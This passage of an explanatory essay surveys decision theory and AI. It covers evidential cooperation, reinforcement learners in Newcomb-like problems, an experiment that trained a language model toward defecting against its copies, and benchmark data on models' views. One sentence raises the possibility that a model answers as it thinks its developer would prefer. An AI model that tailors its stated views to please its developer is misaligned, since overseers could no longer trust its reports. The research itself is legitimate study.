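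Other experiments support the idea that models respond to expected similarity in reasoning. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analyzed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. When a partner's choices correlated with the model's own, the model cooperated as much with a stranger as with another instance of itself. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) had agents infer similarity from behavior instead of receiving a score. Agents that planned optimally settled into stable cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to each agent treating its own deliberation as evidence of what a similar partner will do.

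### Cooperation with agents one will never meet

Oesterheld extends superrationality to agents too far apart to influence or observe each other. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who think about such problems the way people here do but have different values. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and has already reduced it to a very low level nearby. They can reduce it a little more, which is worth 1 by their values, or create a flourishing society, which is worth 100 to distant agents who value art, science and happiness. A distant agent who values art may face the reverse choice, in a world full of art and suffering. If the two reason alike, the first agent's choice to create the flourishing society is evidence that the second will choose to reduce suffering.

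The argument requires both agents to care about what happens in the other's part of the universe and to have some idea of the other's values. It doesn't require any particular pair to help each other. An agent may help those who can't benefit its values, because its choice is also evidence about the choices of others who can.

Oesterheld concedes that the necessary correlations are usually missing on Earth, where people have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. Weak correlations might be enough among distant agents because there are so many of these agents. If an agent's choice to cooperate raises its estimate that each of a billion others will cooperate by one percentage point, it can expect ten million more of them to cooperate.

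Some of the correlations could be negative, so that cooperating would be evidence that others defect. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely to matter much. Learning that one randomly chosen agent cooperates should normally raise one's estimate of how many do. Opposition within a group is also limited, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C act alike.

A more serious objection is that an agent's decisions may correlate mainly with those of agents who already share its values, and it has little to gain from compromising with them. Oesterheld replies that agents with very different values can use the same decision theory. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, finds it plausible that the correlation is much stronger between agents who share values than between those who don't.

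Large numbers don't remove this problem. Suppose a billion distant agents share the agent's values, and cooperating makes each of them ten percentage points more likely to cooperate. Then 100 million more of them cooperate, and each gives up 1 by those values, for a total loss of 100 million. Suppose another billion agents have different values and become only 0.01 percentage points more likely to cooperate. That adds 100,000 gifts worth 100 each to the original agent, for a total gain of 10 million. Cooperating is then bad news overall, and it still would be if both groups were a thousand times larger.

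Whether cooperation is worthwhile therefore depends on how these correlations compare, and nobody knows how to calculate them. Oesterheld suspects there is no simple rule for how decisions in different situations correlate, and that the right answer probably depends on an agent's prior beliefs. Someone who overestimates how similar a partner on Earth is may discover the mistake when the partner defects. There is no such feedback with distant agents, because nobody here will ever learn what they did.

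## What learning agents, language models and people choose

Few AI systems have a decision theory programmed into them. Most learn from text and rewards, and this training can lead them to make the choices a particular theory recommends, even if nobody intended that. Most people have never studied decision theory, but researchers have asked them what they would choose and have also observed their choices.

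### Learners that assign values to acts

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out acts and gradually favors those that bring more numerical reward. Researchers usually model its surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and the act. The agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes each act in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues defined Newcomblike decision processes, in which the rewards and next states can also depend directly on the policy.

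In one of their examples, a company tests careful and aggressive driving in its self-driving cars on randomly chosen days, and other drivers can't tell which style a car is using. Careful driving may do better in the test because it prevents accidents and makes journeys only a little longer. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they are careful, other drivers cut them off, which makes journeys much longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The test didn't show this because it varied how the cars drove while other drivers' expectations stayed the same.

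Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has 5 in the clear box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor knows the probability p that the agent one-boxes, and it fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average, and two-boxing pays 10p + 5. A policy of one-boxing with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10.

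A value-based learner estimates how much reward each act brings and mostly takes the act with the highest estimate. Suppose it one-boxes 80% of the time. One-boxing then brings 8 on average and two-boxing brings 13, so the learner two-boxes more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and both averages fall, but two-boxing still brings 5 more. The learner ends up two-boxing every time and earning 5.

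Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates of how good each act is become accurate, and it eventually takes only the acts with the highest estimates, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose acts still look best given that the agent follows it. When the learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when both players following it is a Nash equilibrium. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever policy the two players share, so the learner can settle only on defection, as causal decision theory (CDT) recommends.

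The result depends on what the predictor responds to. Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if the predictor instead forecasts each individual choice with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize in a way the predictor fails to foresee. If the accuracy is high, the learner usually finds the opaque box full when it one-boxes and empty when it two-boxes, so it learns to one-box. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can at least imitate randomness, and someone with its source code can know the probabilities it uses.

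### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy exists if rewards and next states depend continuously on the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. Many learners choose the act with the highest estimated reward, except in a small and shrinking share of trials where they choose at random. Such a learner never divides its choices evenly, so it can't settle on any policy.

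Other learners give every act some probability and favor the better ones more strongly as time passes. They can settle on a mixture if this change is slow enough. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of Death in Damascus in which escaping Death is worth 10, meeting him in Aleppo 5 and meeting him in Damascus 0. The learners reliably came to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time, which is both the ratifiable policy and the best one. But in one decision problem with three acts, even these learners provably never settle, because they move away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they come near it.

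In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner. In simulations, learners kept switching from one favorite move to another, and each phase lasted longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues think learners never settle in this game either, but they have not proved it.

One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of acts. In the version of Newcomb's problem above, a learner that compared policies would find that one-boxing every time earns 10 and two-boxing every time earns 5. Earlier work found that learners of this kind usually come to prefer what evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends. Researchers would still have to make the method practical for large problems, which have far more policies than acts.

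### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent. After acting, the agent updates its beliefs on both its action and what it then observes, so its action can be evidence about other agents. It plans using these beliefs, which makes it a kind of EDT agent.

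In one example, two such agents play the twin dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents run the same program but don't know it. Each initially assigns probability c to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same range of policies as its own. An agent cooperates only if it is more than 50% confident that it faces a copy.

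Suppose both defect for several rounds. Let m be the probability, judged at the start, that a randomly drawn policy would defect throughout those rounds. If the players are copies, this has to happen only once, because one policy determines both players' acts. If they are independent, it has to happen twice. Each agent's confidence that the other is a copy therefore rises to

c / (c + (1 − c) × m).

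If c is 0.3, for example, the agents defect in the first round. If m is 0.6 after one round and 0.4 after two, their confidence rises to about 42% and then 52%, so they cooperate from the third round onward. If c is 0.1 and m never falls below 0.2, their confidence never exceeds 36%, so they always defect. Identical agents can therefore settle into cooperation or defection, depending on their initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues think a preference for simple hypotheses would favor cooperation, because describing a universe with two copies takes less information than describing one with two unrelated agents.

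These agents avoid the main difficulty for functional decision theory (FDT), which is having to suppose that a fixed program gives an output it doesn't give. They are uncertain which program they are running, and each possible act is evidence about that. But they are mathematical ideals that no computer could fully run. They can also become trapped by a false belief. An agent might take any departure from its usual behavior as evidence that it lives in a terrible universe, so it would never depart from that behavior and never discover that it was wrong. Present-day language models also predict both their own outputs and what they will observe, but whether their training makes them reason like these agents is an open question.

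### Agents that plan for the worst case

Another weakness of ordinary learning agents is that they assume one of their hypotheses describes the world correctly. Infra-Bayesian agents are designed to work without this assumption. They can leave some possibilities without probabilities and choose the policy with the best worst-case result across those possibilities. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small working version and tested it on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the clear box and up to $10 in the opaque one (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026).

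The predictor reads the agent's probability of one-boxing and has accuracy r. Switching from always two-boxing to always one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by 2r − 1 and gives up $1. One-boxing is therefore better when 10 × (2r − 1) is more than 1, which means r is above 0.55. The agent one-boxed above this accuracy and two-boxed below it. But it already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The result shows that an agent that compares policies one-boxes, as EDT would, but it provides little evidence about the value of preparing for the worst.

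Preparing for the worst can also lower an agent's score when most worlds are safe. In another test, an agent repeatedly chose between two options. The option that usually earned more points could also lose 1,000 points in dangerous worlds. When 99% of worlds were dangerous, a conventional agent that thought only 1% were dangerous typically fell about 610 points short of the best possible policy, while the infra-Bayesian agent fell 9.6 points short. When 99% of worlds were safe and the conventional agent knew it, the conventional agent typically fell 0.4 points short and the infra-Bayesian agent 39.6.

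### Training a language model against its copies

In August 2026, researchers tested whether training a language model on the twin dilemma would change its general views about decision theory. They used Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each prompt told the model that another instance with the same weights was reading the same prompt. In half of the prompts, cooperating cost the model 1 point and gave its copy 2:

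| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Model defects | 2 | 0 |

In the others, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2. The 32 prompts presented the dilemma in different ways. In one, two market vendors each decided whether to hold or slash their prices. In another, the model wrote a haiku, and mentioning a river counted as cooperating. None of the prompts used words like "prisoner" or "cooperate", but the model reliably recognized the dilemma.

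At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers scored each response by the average points it would earn against the other 15. Training then made responses with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 responses cooperate. Each cooperating response meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and scores (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47. Each defecting response meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and scores 24/15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training favors the defectors. The same happens in every group that contains both kinds of response, because defecting earns more against any opponent. If the model always cooperated, every response would score 1, but as defection spreads, the average falls toward 0. The scoring compares responses while holding the others fixed, just as CDT holds the copy's act fixed.

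Training continued for 70 steps, until the model's behavior stopped changing. In sample answers to the vendor prompt from the first and 35th steps, the model considered the dominance argument but held its price because it concluded that identical instances would choose alike. In a sample from the last step, it again noted that the other vendor was the same model, but slashed its price because that was the dominant choice.

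The model's abstract opinions changed too. Researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory it thought was correct, and its answer was CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. They also gave it 130 questions about its attitudes from DTBench, a benchmark on Newcomb-like problems. On 24 questions, its answer moved from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, while 2 answers moved the other way. The net shift was about 32% of the answers that only EDT had supported. Only 3 of the 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 3 were abstract, so the change went well beyond the kind of problem used in training.

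### How far the experiment generalizes

The researchers claim only that such an effect is possible. They chose the setting because it made the effect easy to observe, and they consider it very unlikely that companies train their models on anything so close to the twin dilemma. Training on more ordinary tasks with several agents might push models toward CDT much more weakly and less consistently, though companies might do far more of it. Developers might also find it easy to reverse the effect by training a model toward the views they want it to have. The experiment involved one model, and nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect would be when companies train commercial systems.

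Defecting in such a test does not always indicate causal reasoning either. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two instances with the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating but may choose differently. If a model had the information that this probability was exactly 90%, its own choice would be no evidence about its copy's, and EDT would recommend defecting. If it had only the information that it always cooperates or always defects, EDT would recommend cooperating, because its copy would make the same choice.

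A model could also consider every probability of cooperation from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance that its copy cooperates would then be 2/3 if the model cooperates and 1/3 if it defects. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and defecting is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so EDT recommends defecting here too. The changes in the model's stated views are therefore better evidence of a move toward CDT than its defections are.

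The researchers suggest a defense in which the model chooses the policy that would work best if every instance in its position followed it. The model would always cooperate in the dilemma above, so training would have no defecting responses to favor. This defense fails if defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points. The best shared policy is then to cooperate with probability 3/4, which earns an average of 1.125 points, compared with 1 for always cooperating. Some responses would defect by chance, and training would make defection more common until the model no longer followed the policy. Giving the model an outside source of random numbers might help, because it would not have to learn to randomize internally.

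### What language models know and what they prefer

DTBench tests language models' knowledge of decision theory separately from their opinions about it. According to the research group Epoch AI, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of which Caspar Oesterheld wrote for the benchmark. A model's score is based on the 407 questions that have objectively correct answers, such as those asking what a given theory recommends in a given case. Random guessing would score 40%. The other 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether to one-box, and don't count toward the score because they have no agreed answers.

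Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the first set correctly. Cooper had checked every question independently, and the two researchers expect a perfect reasoner to score at or very near 100%. The strongest models therefore have little room to improve at working out what the theories imply, at least on questions of this kind.

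Models that score higher on the first set also tend to give fewer answers that favor CDT on the second. Oesterheld and others first reported this in 2024, and Anthropic later found the same pattern in its own tests. Across all the models tested, the correlation is about 0.8, where 1 would mean that one score perfectly predicts the other. Among Anthropic's models it is almost perfect, but among OpenAI's it is much weaker:

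| Correlation of attitudes against CDT with | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the questions with correct answers | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Rating in a public ranking of chatbots | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Release date | 0.97 | 0.45 |

Anthropic's figure for release dates covers only its flagship models.

The benchmark mostly doesn't distinguish EDT from FDT, because the two theories usually give the same answers to its questions. When researchers asked models for their favorite theory, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT all 100 times. Many of the answers scored as evidential may therefore come from models that would reject EDT.

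### Why more capable models might turn away from CDT

More capable models may lean further toward EDT partly because they are better at working out what it recommends, but this doesn't fully explain the trend. The benchmark's creators tested the explanation by grouping questions about the same scenario. If all models leaned toward EDT equally and differed only in understanding, a model's attitude toward a scenario would depend only on how well it understood that scenario. But after accounting for this understanding, the creators found that a model's overall ability still helped to predict its attitude.

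The models' training text is another possible explanation. In a 2013 survey of more than a thousand users of the LessWrong forum, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. The forum's users have written a great deal about these problems, and larger models may absorb more of what they wrote. Anthropic may also train on more of this material than other companies do, and some other companies may train their models on Claude's answers. Leaving out Anthropic's models lowers the correlation only from 0.8 to 0.78, so the cause of the trend is not confined to that company. Outsiders can't check these ideas further, because they don't know exactly what text the companies use.

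Models may also defer to people they regard as experts. In one test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the usual way, but took one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. Deference to philosophers therefore made this model more causal, the opposite of the trend. Deference to other people could still help explain the trend. For example, Claude might give the answer it thinks Anthropic would prefer, a possibility this test did not address.

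One DTBench question describes the LessWrong survey and asks whether, in light of it, the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Kimi K2.6 chose CDT in 11.8% of its answers before it was trained on the twin dilemma and in 25.4% afterward. In one answer before the training, it reasoned that such a large majority in a well-informed group was evidence for EDT. In an answer from an earlier training run, it dismissed the forum's users as amateurs and chose CDT. Even before training, though, it sometimes wrote similar things when it chose CDT, so the training probably made it more inclined toward CDT without making it generally more hostile to the forum.

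Training with other agents could push models in either direction. A model that is rewarded jointly with its copies might learn to treat their choices as linked to its own, while one that competes with them might learn to defect, as Kimi did. Researchers don't know how much of either kind of training the companies do, or whether it is enough to affect models' answers to abstract questions.

CDT may also be wrong, and better reasoners may be more likely to notice, but the trend is only weak evidence for this. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date and ability predict attitudes equally well, so anything else the company changed steadily over the same period could explain the trend equally well. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have thought about a problem independently. A model can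 also know exactly what CDT recommends without accepting it. Kimi moved toward CDT after training that rewarded it for defecting but gave it no new arguments for CDT, and it still answered almost 90% of the factual questions correctly.

### Whether models reason from principle

Small changes to Newcomb's problem can reveal why a model one-boxes. In an informal test in early 2026, seven leading models from American and Chinese companies all chose one box. The tester then asked whether they would still do so if the opaque box could contain only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, the evidential expected value is now 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 × $2,001 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $1,010.01 for two-boxing. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, and would recommend one-boxing only if the accuracy were above about 99.95%.

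DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two-boxing. Grok 4 calculated nearly the same expected values as DeepSeek but continued to one-box. Claude Opus 4.5 also continued to one-box, and wrote that a principled one-boxer should not switch just because the stakes were low. This treats one-boxing as a rule to follow regardless of the expected values, which neither EDT nor FDT recommends. The models that answered a question about the smoking lesion all chose to smoke. Smoking there and originally one-boxing is consistent with FDT, or with EDT plus the tickle defense. But the tester asked each model only a few times, and slight changes in wording affected how confident the models said they were.

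### Surveys of philosophers and the public

People are more divided than these models. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, has twice surveyed professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem. In 2009, about 31% favored two boxes and 21% favored one, while 47% gave some other answer. In 2020, 39% favored two boxes and 31% favored one. In the larger surveys of the general public that Oesterheld collected, respondents split almost evenly, with slightly more favoring one box.

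Such surveys don't show which theory people accept. The writer Brian Tomasik has suggested that someone unsure which theory is right may take one box because of the stakes. If EDT is right and the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing is better by an average of $979,000. If CDT is right, two-boxing is better by only $1,000. Someone who weighs these amounts by their confidence in each theory should one-box even if only 1% confident in EDT. Asking people about the version with $1,001 would help separate this hedging from a belief that one-boxing is rational.

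### What people did when they knew the other's choice

In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published an experiment in which students played a series of prisoner's dilemmas on a computer, each game against a different student. In a typical game, each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 85 and the cooperator got 25. Usually the players didn't know what the other student had chosen, but sometimes the computer told them before they chose.

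| What the player knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other student defected | 3% |
| The other student cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other's choice | 37% |

Someone who would defect whatever the other student did has no causal reason to cooperate when the other's choice is unknown. If players had reasoned this way, the last figure would have fallen between the first two.

EDT can explain the pattern. Cooperating may be a sign that a similar student cooperates too, but only while the player doesn't know the other's choice. With these payoffs, a player who expects the other to make the same choice with probability q should value cooperating at 25 + 50q and defecting at 85 − 55q, so cooperating is better when q is above about 57%.

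Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 students a version of Newcomb's problem, with 20 points in one box and either 250 or nothing in the other. They told the students that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier decisions, and that it had a good record with previous participants. About 65% took only the uncertain box.

Shafir and Tversky offered two explanations other than EDT for the students' choices. One was that people who don't know which situation they are in often fail to work out what they would do in each. The other was what they called quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence something already settled, although they don't really believe it can. To tell these explanations apart from evidential reasoning, an experimenter would also have to measure how strongly each player expected the other student to make the same choice.
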